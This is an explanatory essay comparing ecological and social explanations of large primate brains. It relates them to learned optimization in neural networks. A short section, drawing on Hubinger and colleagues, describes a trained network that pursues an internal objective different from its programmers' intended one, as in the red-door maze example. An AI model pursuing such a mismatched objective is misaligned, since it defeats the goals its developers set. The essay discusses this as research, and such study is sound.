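# Ecological and social explanations of large brains, and their counterparts in AI training

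## What do the two hypotheses claim, and what is learned optimization?

Biologists have argued since the 1960s about why some lineages, especially primates, evolved brains much larger than expected for their body size. Most of the proposed explanations fall into two groups. According to the ecological-intelligence hypothesis, large brains evolved to solve problems set by the non-social environment, especially finding and processing food. According to the social-intelligence hypothesis, they evolved to manage competition, cooperation and bonds with members of the same species. Artificial intelligence researchers have a similar question about neural networks, which are also produced by a selection process. They want to know which kinds of training produce a network that reacts by learned rules and which produce one that searches among its options.

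The biological dispute exists because brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, cite estimates that the human brain takes about 20% of resting metabolic rate (the energy a body uses at rest) in adults, about 52% in infants and about 66% at a peak in childhood. The adult brain is only about 2% of the body's mass. Most mammals use 3 to 4% of their resting energy on the brain, and monkeys and apes about 8%, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. The childhood figures are less settled than the adult ones. The subplate paper cites 87% for newborns and 44% for five-year-olds, so its estimates fall during years when the other estimates rise. On either set of figures, natural selection should reduce an organ that uses this much energy unless it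 improves survival or reproduction enough to compensate.

### Food, rivals and companions

The ecological case starts from the fact that leaves are available nearly everywhere in a forest, while a given kind of fruit grows on scattered trees and ripens for a short time. Clutton-Brock and Harvey (1980), in *Primates, brains and ecology*, found that within primate families, folivores (species that eat mainly leaves) have smaller brains for their body size than frugivores (species that eat mainly fruit). Brain size also correlated with the size of the home range, the area over which an animal moves. Harvey, Clutton-Brock and Mace (1980), in *Brain size and ecology in small mammals and primates*, reported that brain size was linked to diet and foraging strategy in small mammals too.

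The hypothesis explains these correlations by proposing that fruit-eaters need larger brains to remember where trees are and predict when each will have ripe fruit. The usual example, from the primatologist Katharine Milton, is that spider monkeys, which eat mostly fruit, range more widely and have relatively larger brains than howler monkeys, which eat mostly leaves (summarised in Mars, Neubert and colleagues, 2014, *Primate comparative neuroscience using magnetic resonance imaging*). Other versions of the hypothesis stress handling food rather than finding it, such as the manipulative skill needed to get something edible out of a casing.

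Alison Jolly made an early argument for the social explanation in a 1966 paper on lemurs, the primates of Madagascar. Social lemurs live in groups like those of other primates and learn from one another, but they lack monkeys' skill with objects. Jolly inferred that primate society probably came first and that primate intelligence developed within it.

Ten years later, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made a fuller statement in *The social function of intellect* (1976), acknowledging in a postscript that Jolly had anticipated him on several points. He challenged the assumption that intellect exists for practical invention, the kind Robinson Crusoe needed while alone on his island, because he thought practical life requires much less reasoning than it seems to. Chimpanzees that fish for termites learn which probe works by trial and error or by imitation, and he doubted that anyone could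 have deduced the right one beforehand. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plentiful food, few predators and little to do. Yet apes reason impressively in laboratory tests. If foraging does not require that ability, something else in the wild presumably does, and Humphrey proposed that it was dealing with other apes.

In the task Humphrey had in mind, one animal wants to change what another does, but the other is also intelligent and will respond, so the first has to look ahead as a chess player does. He described this planning as a decision tree, rooted in the present situation, with branches for the moves and replies under consideration. An animal's social rivals belong to its own breeding population, so if outwitting them brings more offspring, cleverness spreads and the next generation faces cleverer rivals. Humphrey called this feedback a "ratchet" and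 expected it to run until intelligence became a burden in itself, most likely because social arguments took too long to resolve. He thought subsistence skill had the opposite effect, because once the young can copy a technique, they need less intelligence to feed themselves.

Humphrey had little evidence for this beyond field reports and his own observation, as he admitted. There were no agreed measures of social complexity or intelligence, and he himself raised two awkward cases, wolves, which live in complex societies but may not be especially intelligent, and orang-utans, for which the reverse holds. The chess comparison gives a reason why a decision tree would be useful in a monkey group, but it does not show that monkeys use one. A monkey might manage nearly as well with a few rules of thumb about whom to avoid and whom to groom.

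Later writers disagreed about what makes social life mentally demanding. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis of 1988 emphasized competition for food and mates. The typical task became tactical deception, which means misleading a companion to get something it would otherwise keep. The best-known social explanation today is the social brain hypothesis, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar developed from a relation between group size and the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. In its recent form, the demanding task is to maintain bonds and coordinate with companions so that the group stays together.

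Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, object that the Machiavellian version doesn't explain why animals would stay in a group whose members mainly exploit one another. Hoofed animals gather in large herds on rich pasture, with plenty of others to exploit, yet they have developed neither the scheming nor the large brains. The objection seems fair, although it comes from advocates of the rival version. Their own explanation is that a bonded group lets its members find food more efficiently or hold off predators, so the social brain hypothesis, strictly stated, starts from an ecological problem. Humphrey's account does too, since he thought complex societies arose partly because the young could learn subsistence techniques in them. The two families of hypothesis are therefore less opposed than their names suggest. Much of the dispute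 is about whether animals need big brains to think about food or about companions.

The cultural brain hypothesis is a further proposal, on which brains grow to store and manage useful knowledge, much of it learned from others.

### Relative brain size and shared ancestry

Any test of these ideas has to account for body size, because big animals have big brains whatever their way of life. Biologists therefore mostly use relative brain size, which is brain size compared with what is expected for an animal's body size. Grabowski and colleagues estimated from 183 primate species that brain volume rises roughly as body mass to the power 0.56. In an invented example, a typical 1 kg monkey has a brain of 20 cubic centimetres. A typical 8 kg monkey should then have a brain about 3.2 (8^0.56) times as large, or 64 cubic centimetres. An 8 kg species with a brain of 80 cubic centimetres is 25% above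 expectation, and one with 48 is 25% below, even though its brain is more than twice the size of the 1 kg monkey's.

The answer depends on the exponent, for which their 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.62. Across that range, the 80-cubic-centimetre brain goes from 41% to 10% above expectation. Body mass also accounts for around 80% of the variation in brain volume among primates (both on logarithmic scales), so any contribution from diet or group living has to appear in the remaining fifth. The correction for body mass is itself open to question, since Dunbar and Shultz note that absolute brain size may be the better proxy for cognitive capacity in primates.

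Species are not independent data points either. Suppose ten species of leaf-eating monkey all have small relative brains. If all ten inherited both traits from one leaf-eating ancestor, the traits came together only once, but a plain correlation counts that one event ten times. The phylogenetic comparative method uses the evolutionary tree to account for shared ancestry when comparing species statistically. The most common version treats two species as similar in proportion to the length of the branch they share.

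Grabowski and colleagues think this version is unsuitable for the question because it assumes that brains adapt instantly to a new diet or social system. In their model, brain size drifts at random while moving at a rate α towards an optimum set by the species' way of life. The half-life, ln 2/α, is the time it takes to cover half the distance to the optimum. When they fitted such a model without diet or social life, the half-life was 67% of the age of the primate tree, or about 49 million years, with an interval from about 23 million years to infinity. At the central estimate, a lineage that switched from leaves to fruit five million years ago would have covered only about 7% of the distance to its new optimum. Its present diet would be a poor guide to the pressures that shaped its brain, and so would its present group size if that had changed recently.

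### Learned optimization

A neural network is a computing system whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers choose an objective, and a training procedure such as gradient descent changes the weights in small steps so that the network scores better on it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this training process the base optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities (outputs, policies, plans or strategies) for those that score high by an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through possible weights. The network it produces may or may not fit the definition, and learned optimization has occurred if it does. Hubinger and colleagues call this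 "mesa-optimization", a term they coined from a Greek word for "below", and call such a network a mesa-optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search. The person who designed it did the searching. They say that image classifiers are generally not optimizers either. Their definition depends on a system's internal structure, so good results alone do not show whether the system is an optimizer. A network that plays a game superbly may be comparing lines of play, or it may be using a very large number of learned responses. The origin of the search also matters. TreeQN, a game-playing system they discuss, looks ahead through a tree of possible states because its designers built in the tree search. In learned optimization, a more ordinary network would develop a similar search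 through training alone.

The distinction matters in practice because the objective inside the network may differ from the one the programmers chose. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward in training, so the agent could learn either. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

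They also compare training with biological evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, follow heuristics that selection has fixed, but human brains pursue goals of their own, and people sometimes act directly against the evolutionary objective, as when they decide not to have children. In a footnote, the authors call the comparison "an evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny, but add that it is "to some extent, an existence proof". As an existence proof, it supports the modest claim that a selection process with no foresight has at least once produced something that searches. It does not show which circumstances led to that, but the dispute over foraging and social life might help identify them.

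A finding about large brains does not necessarily apply to flexible behaviour. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave three lemur species a set of tests that other researchers had already given to monkeys and apes. Lemurs have relatively small brains. A grey mouse lemur's brain measures 1.6 cubic centimetres, compared with 368 for a chimpanzee's. The lemurs did worse overall on problems about objects and space but matched the monkeys and apes on social ones. The match is weaker than it sounds because the researchers left the social-learning task, which no lemur solved, out of the comparison. Even so, we would not expect these results if brain size translated directly into performance.

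Planning means choosing an action by representing and comparing its possible later consequences, and flexible behaviour does not require it. In Humphrey's account, chimpanzees fishing for termites adjust their technique according to what succeeds, without working anything out in advance. Humphrey's claim was about intellect, and his argument does not involve brain size.

Planning is much closer to learned optimization. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers, so a network that has acquired one through training is a mesa-optimizer. But a network could also search among possible outputs without looking ahead in time, and a network whose activity only carries information about the future may not be comparing anything. Getting from a correlation between group size and relative brain size to a prediction about neural networks therefore takes several steps, and each needs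 its own evidence.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed some features of tasks and training that should favour learned optimization, but conceded that the conditions for it were "very poorly understood". The biological dispute suggests one way to divide the problem. A network can face many distinct problems in an environment that does not adapt to its behaviour, as a lone forager does, or it can face other agents that respond to what it does and may be learning themselves. Which of these situations is more likely to produce a network that searches or plans internally?

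## Does diet or group living better predict brain size in primates?

Biologists first proposed both hypotheses for primates, and most of the tests compare primate species. Researchers record a brain measurement, diet, range and social life for each species, and look for traits that go with a larger brain. Grabowski and colleagues list 17 such studies from 1980 to 2019. Some support the ecological explanation, others the social one, and a few support both.

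### From group size to diet

Robin Dunbar's 1992 paper on neocortex size and group size provided the best-known evidence for the social explanation. He compared 38 primate genera (groups of closely related species) by their neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien describes two of Dunbar's plots, in which the neocortex ratio rises with average group size but shows no relation to the percentage of fruit in the diet. Dunbar fitted a line through the genera without correcting for their shared ancestry.

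The best-known result favoring diet comes from *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017), which compared whole-brain size across 144 species, correcting for body size and ancestry. This was more than three times as many species as earlier studies had covered, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). The researchers sorted the species into leaf-eaters, fruit-eaters, eaters of both, and omnivores, which also eat animal protein. They measured social life by group size, social system and mating system. Diet predicted brain size, but the social measures did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

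In the same year, Powell, Isler and Barton ran a similar test twice in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (2017), using the same brain volumes with two different compilations of field data, covering about 100 species. Their five predictors were home range, group size, diet (leaf-eating or not), activity by day or night, and life on the ground or in trees. In both datasets, species with larger home ranges had larger brains for their body size, and group size had no significant effect. Diet had a significant effect only when the researchers limited leaf-eaters to species with clear physical adaptations to eating leaves.

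These effects are small. Body mass alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in one dataset and 73% in the other, and adding all five predictors raised those figures only to 80% and 75%. By Powell and colleagues' estimates, a species with a home range a hundred times larger than that of an otherwise similar species has a brain about 12% larger in the first dataset and 22% larger in the second.

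Group size regained some support in *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara, 2021). The study assembled complete records for 83 primates and 85 carnivores and used the internal volume of the skull to measure whole-brain size. It added dietary breadth (the number of types of food a species eats) and social cohesion (a four-step scale from solitary to always social). It compared explanations using a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra variables.

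Dietary breadth was clearly a better predictor of whole-brain size in primates than social cohesion, and using both was only slightly better than using dietary breadth alone. The best model combined dietary breadth and group size with length of pregnancy, age at weaning and maximum lifespan. In that model, doubling group size goes with a brain about 3% larger. But a model with neither social measure scored almost as well, so the case for including group size is weak.

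Chambers and colleagues also looked at the neocortex in 52 primates. Their best model contained diet, home range and two life-history traits but no social measure, although we would expect group size to be the best predictor given Dunbar's result. In this model, leaf-eaters had a larger neocortex than fruit-eaters. That may be an artefact, because leaf-eating primates tend to be large animals and the reported coefficients include no term for the rest of the brain, even though the researchers describe adjusting for it.

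In carnivores, none of the best models of whole-brain, neocortex or cerebellum size included a social measure. (The cerebellum is a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.) Chambers and colleagues suggest that this may be because few carnivores are social. They emphasize home range as the main influence, but it was significant only for the cerebellum. Apart from body mass, only fertility significantly predicted whole-brain size, with smaller brains in carnivores that have more young per year.

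### Allowing for slow adaptation

All these studies from 2017 and 2021 used the common version of the phylogenetic comparative method, to which Grabowski and colleagues object because it treats adaptation as instant. It assumes Brownian motion, in which the logarithm of brain size, y, wanders at random. Over a short time dt it changes by

dy = σ dB,

where dB is random noise and σ sets its strength.

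The model that Grabowski and colleagues used instead, with its pull towards an optimum, is called an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model:

dy = −α(y − θ) dt + b dx + σ dB.

Here θ is the optimal log brain size, α is the rate of adaptation, and b dx is the immediate effect of a change in log body mass, x. The further brain size is from its optimum, the faster it evolves toward it. The researchers estimated which diets and mating systems each lineage had in the past, so the expected brain size of a living species depends on how long its ancestors had each one.

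When they fitted the model to 128 species, the pull was very weak. In the best version, its half-life was about 190 million years, or 2.63 times the 73-million-year age of the primate tree. Over the tree's history, each way of life therefore acts roughly like a steady trend, pushing relative brain size up or down at its own rate. The researchers report the differences as "contrasts", meaning how far apart two lineages would be if each had kept to one way of life for all 73 million years.

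One of the largest contrasts in brain size is between two mating systems. In spatial polygyny, females live apart and one male's range overlaps several of theirs. In polygynandry, males and females both have several mates, usually within a group. Among species that are not leaf specialists, the contrast is 1.11 on the natural-log scale, with a standard error of 0.27, so the polygynandrous lineage would have a brain about three times as large for the same body size (exp(1.11) ≈ 3.03). A living species would show the full difference only if its lineage had the full 73-million-year history. A lineage that switched to polygynandry 20 million years ago would have a brain only about 36% larger (exp(1.11 × 20/73) ≈ 1.36).

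Leaf-eating, by contrast, would reduce relative brain size over the same 73 million years by almost half in polygynandrous species and by 36% in spatially polygynous ones. These estimates are much less certain than the social one, because their standard errors (0.54 and 0.53) are about as large as the log contrasts (−0.67 and −0.44). Grabowski and colleagues think the difference between leaf-eaters and fruit-eaters arose mainly because leaf-eaters' brains shrank, possibly to free energy for a large gut, rather than because fruit-eaters' brains grew.

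Group size had a small negative effect on brain size once the model included diet and mating system. Doubling group size was associated with a 2.7% smaller brain, compared with a 3% larger brain in the model from Chambers and colleagues. The negative effect seems to come entirely from the strepsirrhines, the branch of primates that includes lemurs and lorises.

Together, diet, mating system and group size raised the share of variation explained from 80% with body mass alone to 87%. That is about 35% of what body mass had left unexplained. (The article's text gives 31%, which does not fit the figures in its own table.)

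Much of the threefold contrast may come from a single ancient event, which would make it weaker support for the social hypothesis than it appears. The shift from spatial polygyny to polygynandry coincides with a jump in relative brain size in the ancestors of monkeys and apes, after the tarsiers had split off. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, note that stable foraging groups appeared at about the time primates became active by day. If daylight vision required a larger brain, it could have produced the same jump. Grabowski and colleagues considered activity period as a predictor, and their best model for all primates left it out, but it is hard to separate the effects of two changes statistically when they happen together only once.

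The strepsirrhines offer a partial check because they include both nocturnal and diurnal species. The shift from nocturnal to diurnal activity in monogamous species gives a sixfold contrast, and the shift from monogamy to polygynandry in diurnal species gives a further contrast of about three and a half times. Social life therefore seems to matter even among diurnal strepsirrhines, although the analysis covers only 28 species and its model contains no effect of diet.

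The pattern is different again in American monkeys. Their brains adapt quickly, with a half-life of about 1.3 million years, and diet and mating system explain 93% of the variation in brain size that body mass doesn't explain. Some of that close fit is probably chance, because the 32 species are divided among six combinations of diet and mating system. Grabowski and colleagues conclude that no single rule covers all primates, which seems right because the best model changes so much from one branch to the next.

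### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because they use different predictors. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, fitted all 63 combinations of six common predictors to data on brain and neocortex size, and found that the choice of predictors "fundamentally changes the conclusions". The predictors correlate with one another and with body size, so a variable can look important simply because a related one is missing. Fruit-eaters, for instance, tend to have larger home ranges, so if a model includes only one of these traits, the estimated effect of that trait will combine the effects of both.

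Grabowski and colleagues ran into the same problem with mating systems in monkeys and apes. When their model included diet, brains grew fastest in species that live in harems (one male with several females) and don't eat mainly leaves. But when they considered mating system alone, a shift from polygynandry to harems lowered the trend by 48%.

The sample of species matters too. Much of the evidence for group size comes from brain measurements that Heinz Stephan and colleagues published in 1981. When Powell and colleagues cut both of their datasets down to the species in Stephan's list, the best model included group size and leaf-eating. With all the species included, group size appeared in only two of the seven best models, both of which also included home range, diet and activity period. All of these models used whole-brain size, so the selection of species was enough to make the group-size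 effect appear.

The choice of field data can change the result, even for the same species. When Powell and colleagues matched their two datasets for species and brain volumes, so that only the field data differed, diet was significant in one and home range in the other. Shultz and Dunbar consider the diet data of DeCasien and colleagues inconsistent with other published records.

Group size is a particularly unreliable measure. Powell and colleagues cite yellow baboon groups of between 8 and 44 animals within one study population. Across baboon populations and subspecies, estimates of group size differ about 20-fold and home ranges about 100-fold. Comparative studies reduce this variation to one average per species. For some species, even the definition of a group is unclear. The aye-aye, a nocturnal lemur, forages alone but may belong to a scattered community of about eight, so its group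 size could be recorded as one or eight.

Even a perfect count of a group's members would be a poor measure of social complexity, since living among a hundred animals that ignore one another is less demanding than living among ten that form alliances. Shultz and Dunbar say that the difficulty comes not from numbers but from what larger groups involve, such as more competition for food and more varied relationships. This could explain why Grabowski and colleagues found a large effect of mating system and a slightly negative effect of group size. However, the social brain hypothesis became well known through results based on group size. If its supporters can switch to mating system or social cohesion whenever group size fails to predict brain size, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute.

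Whole-brain size has a similar weakness as a measure of cognition. Primates active by day have relatively large visual areas and relatively small areas for smell, so these differences partly cancel out in whole-brain size. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) argues for studying particular regions instead. Better measures won't necessarily favour the social explanation, though. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the distance a species travels each day had about ten times the weight of group size in predicting whole-brain size, but that study covered only five species, too few for a firm conclusion.

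### The social side's reply

Shultz and Dunbar argue that the conflict comes mostly from how studies measure the brain. They reviewed 44 published analyses of primate brains and counted how many found a significant link with each kind of trait.

| Brain measure | Significant link with social measures | Significant link with ecological measures |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute brain size | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
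| Size of the neocortex or its parts | 4 of 6 | no tests |
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Relative brain size | 7 of 15 | 6 of 7 for leaf-eating, 1 of 5 for home range |

In their view, social life is associated with how much processing capacity a species has, while diet is associated with how large a brain it can support for its body size. They think the first relationship reflects selection and the second reflects a constraint. They also object to the routine correction for body size, because it measures whether a brain is larger than average for an animal of that size rather than how much capacity it has. In the studies they reviewed, absolute brain size and neocortex measures predicted performance on cognitive tests better than relative brain size did.

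There are still good reasons to correct for body size. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, accept that absolute brain size predicts cognitive ability better, but point out that larger bodies need more neural tissue to do the same work. A larger animal has more skin to monitor, and its signals have to travel farther. Without the correction, any trait common in large species will tend to correlate with brain size, even if it has nothing to do with cognition.

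The counts are small. Two negative results for ecology and absolute brain size are weak evidence that no relation exists, and none of the studies Shultz and Dunbar found had tested ecology against neocortex size. They also acknowledge that many studies share the same brain data and that researchers may not report null results. The pattern for neocortex ratio, six of six against one of five, is the most impressive in the table, but we should not treat it as six independent confirmations.

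They also ran a path analysis, which uses a set of regressions to work out how several variables might influence one another. Body size, group size and fruit-eating together best predicted whole-brain size, while group size and the size of the rest of the brain best predicted neocortex size. The ecological data came from Powell and colleagues, who had found little effect of group size in the same data. Powell and colleagues had already objected to this use of path analysis, arguing that it arranges correlations according to a causal hypothesis and cannot discover causes. Any instability in the data also affects the results of the path analysis.

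### Which came first?

A positive correlation between brain size and group size could arise because life in larger groups favoured larger brains, or because brain size limits how many relationships an animal can manage. The title of Dunbar's 1992 paper describes neocortex size as "a constraint on group size". If brain size is such a constraint, foraging might have enlarged the brain first, which then allowed animals to live in larger groups.

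Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, tried to recover the order of events. He revisited an old idea called brain lag, which holds that body size changes first and brain size catches up later. If so, the larger of two recently separated species should have a small brain for its body, and this shortfall should disappear in pairs that separated longer ago. Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn had looked for this pattern in 1999 and did not find it. Dunbar used the same brain data, covering 31 pairs of living species from Stephan's list, but took newer separation dates from genetic studies.

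With those dates the pattern appeared, and time since separation correlated with relative brain size at 0.45. In monkeys and apes, brains continued to grow beyond the size expected for the body. Pairs with larger differences in relative brain size also had larger differences in group size (a correlation of 0.61) and in the percentage of fruit in the diet (0.42). Dunbar proposes that primates moving into places with more predators needed larger groups, that larger groups required larger brains, and that fruit helped supply the energy for them.

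To test the direction of causation, Dunbar compared six possible causal chains linking group size, brain size and body size. Only the chain from group size to brain size to body size was significant. However, that chain and its reverse predict the same pattern of correlations, so a difference in significance between them cannot show which way causation ran. The result also seems to conflict with his evidence that body size changes before brain size. He argues that bodies are easier to change, so they grow first and later supply the spare energy for a larger brain.

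Dunbar's strongest correlations should also be given less weight. He sorted the pairs into five clusters by their distance from a sloping line and fitted a line within each cluster, which raised the average correlation to 0.93, but points sorted this way are bound to lie close to lines parallel to the original one. All the pairs come from Stephan's list, so the study cannot be used to rebut the finding by Powell and colleagues that the group-size effect depends on those species. Dunbar dismisses two studies that found no link between brain size and group size, saying that they tested constraints on brain size rather than selection for it. That objection assumes his causal account, which is in dispute.

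Shultz and Dunbar make a different argument, based on the order in which traits evolved. Stable groups appeared early in primate history, whereas tool use and the extraction of hidden foods are limited to a few lineages and mostly evolved recently. They infer that group living was the original pressure for larger brains, which were later used for clever foraging. This is a reasonable argument against tool use as the first cause, but it has little bearing on the need to remember when and where fruit will ripen. Grabowski and colleagues think the ancestors of monkeys and apes probably already ate fruit, so that need may be at least as old as stable groups.

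Studying selection within a living species avoids some of these problems, because researchers can test whether individuals with larger brains leave more offspring. *Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness* (2021) reports no detectable relation between brain volume and fitness in a free-ranging primate, although brain volume varied and was partly inherited, as it must be for selection to act on it. This is only weak evidence against either hypothesis, because a single population today may face none of the pressures that mattered millions of years ago.

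In their 2017 review, Dunbar and Shultz conceded that virtually all studies of the question are correlational. The best-supported correlation for relative brain size is that primates specialized for eating leaves have smaller brains than other primates of the same body size. The link between group living and neocortex size is also hard to dismiss, although it depends more on which species and measures researchers choose. Neither correlation shows that diet or group living made primates better at solving problems, and the one with leaf-eating could arise even if eating leaves required as much thinking as other diets.

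## Do richer diets demand larger brains, or only pay for them?

There are two ways to explain why primates that specialize in leaves have relatively small brains. The demand explanation is that fruit is hard to find, so selection favours fruit-eaters that can remember and predict where it will be. The constraint explanation is that nearly any primate would benefit from a larger brain, and a rich diet or a small gut frees the energy to run one. Only the demand explanation supports the ecological-intelligence hypothesis. If diet only supplies the energy, the brain could have grown for social reasons or any others. The same distinction applies to neural networks, with limits on computing power in place of limits on energy.

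Biologists often use "ecological" both for the idea that richer diets demand larger brains and for the idea that richer diets supply the energy larger brains need. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, for instance, summarizes the primate work by noting that fruit diets require spatial memory and also provide more energy.

### One correlation, two explanations

In 1981 Katharine Milton described the search for rainforest fruit as a complex daily puzzle. DeCasien and colleagues added a feedback loop, in which a larger brain makes foraging more efficient and the extra food then supports the larger brain.

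Brain sizes alone cannot separate the two readings, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a brain of size B brings a benefit of a ln B and a burden of cB, where a measures how useful brain tissue is and c is the burden of supporting each unit of it. The benefit exceeds the burden by the most when a/B = c, so the best brain size is B = a/c. That size doubles if fruit-eating either doubles the usefulness of brain tissue or halves the burden of supporting it.

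The two readings do make different predictions about other things:

| Evidence | Demand reading | Constraint reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses on the family tree | Brains grow after a lineage takes up fruit, and may shrink if it gives fruit up | Brains shrink when a lineage adapts to leaves; taking up fruit allows growth but does not cause it |
| Fruit-eaters with different brain sizes, facing the same search problem | Larger-brained species forage more efficiently | No particular difference |
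| Rich food that is easy to find | No growth | Growth, if a larger brain is useful for anything |

Losses are weak evidence because they are consistent with both readings. Comparing foraging skill is more informative because only the demand reading requires a difference in skill.

### Where does the energy come from?

The best-known constraint argument is the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet on their figures the human resting metabolic rate was about normal for a primate. They concluded that some other organ must use less energy. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* notes that gut and brain tissue have similar metabolic needs. The human gut is unusually small, and Aiello and Wheeler calculated that this saves almost all of the extra energy the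 brain uses. A small gut works only with food that is easy to digest, so they linked brain growth to a better diet.

Aiello and Wheeler's hypothesis also includes some demand for a larger brain. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* points out that *Homo erectus* needed "more complex foraging behaviour" to get richer food, a step that Aiello and Wheeler mentioned only briefly. If that behaviour required a larger brain, foraging helped select for the brain as well as supplying the energy for it.

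Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler tested the proposed trade-off between brain and gut size in 2011, using organ masses and brain volumes for 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. If the brain generally grows at the gut's expense, species with large brains for their body size should have small guts. They found no such relation. In *Big brains explained*, a commentary on the study, Potts (2011) wrote that the typical trade-off in mammals was between brain size and fat reserves. Fat helps an animal survive a lean season, and cleverness in finding food might do the same, so this result may even favour the view that richer diets demand larger brains.

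The study is strong evidence against the expensive-tissue hypothesis as a general rule, but weaker evidence against a trade-off in particular lineages, since 23 primates is a small sample. Isler and van Schaik (2014), in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, allow that the hypothesis may still explain the difference between humans and the great apes. But even in humans, a smaller gut isn't the only source of energy for a larger brain. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) reports that, after allowing for body size and activity, humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orang-utans. Much of the difference comes from a higher resting metabolic rate, which Aiello and Wheeler had assumed humans did not have. Humans also had the highest percentage of body fat, so they don't fit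 the general mammal trade-off between body fat and brain size.

Isler and van Schaik's broader expensive-brain hypothesis, set out in *The Expensive Brain* (2009), holds that an animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy, spending less on something else, or both. The savings can come from digestion, movement, growth or reproduction, so the lack of a trade-off between brain and gut does not refute the hypothesis.

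Studies support several of these routes. *Metabolic costs of brain size evolution* (Isler and van Schaik, 2006) found that brain size rises with resting metabolic rate. Isler and van Schaik's later review reports that metabolic rate accounts for up to 35% of the variation in relative brain size among primates, and that primates with better diets have higher metabolic rates. Large-brained mammals also meet part of the energy demand by growing and breeding more slowly. *Why are there so few smart mammals (but so many smart birds)?* (Isler and van Schaik, 2008) found that their longer lives don't fully make up for this, so their populations cannot grow as fast.

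The framework also explains cases that a purely social account does not easily explain. Lemurs seem to face social challenges similar to monkeys' but have smaller brains, and the lemur family Lemuridae has an unusually low metabolic rate. Isler and van Schaik call such obstacles "filters", which stop a species from turning the benefits of a larger brain into more surviving offspring. A gut adapted to fibrous food is another filter, because it limits how much energy the animal can reliably extract.

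But the framework assumes much of what is in dispute. Isler and van Schaik suggest that nearly all primates would gain from being smarter, so differences in brain size mostly reflect how large a brain each species can sustain. The framework can therefore predict which species will have large brains without identifying what they use them for. Isler and van Schaik also accept that a good diet may be a product of intelligence, since a clever animal can find better food. The correlation between metabolic rate and brain size likewise doesn't show which causes which.

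### Breeding guppies for brain size

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing brain size directly, as Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues did with Trinidadian guppies, a small freshwater fish. They published the first results in 2013. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal 2015) describes the procedure. A guppy's brain can be weighed only after dissection, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two clutches, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They scored each pair by how far both parents' brains were above or below the size expected for their body length.

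The researchers started with three sets of 75 pairs. In each set, the offspring of the quarter with the largest brains founded a large-brained line, and the offspring of the quarter with the smallest brains founded a small-brained one. For the next generation, they bred from the offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs in each direction. Because there were three lines of each kind, a difference between large- and small-brained lines that appeared in all three sets was unlikely to be due to chance in one family.

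The large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, as the expensive-tissue and expensive-brain hypotheses predict. Kotrschal found no difference in digestive efficiency or readiness to feed, so they did not compensate by digesting their food better. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

The larger brains also had benefits. Large-brained females did better on a learning task involving number. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether this showed that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Later evidence mostly supports their interpretation. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But in *Brain size does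 not predict learning strategies*, female guppies had to tell two colours apart while the researchers reversed the correct answer ten times, and brain size did not predict whether a fish adopted an efficient strategy.

The experiment provides good evidence that a larger brain can cause a smaller gut, at least in guppies. It does not show that a richer diet would cause a larger brain, because the researchers bred the fish for brain size themselves. Nor does it show that the same trade-off occurred in primates. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello, whose hypothesis the experiment supports, said she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted similar work on mammals such as mice.

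The researchers selected the guppies only for brain weight, yet the fish improved at several unrelated tasks. If primates are similar, a species whose brain grew for social reasons might also become a better forager.

### Did fruit-eaters gain or leaf-eaters lose?

Grabowski and colleagues inferred losses of brain size in leaf-eaters. One of their two explanations is that a large gut limits brain size by taking energy away from the brain.

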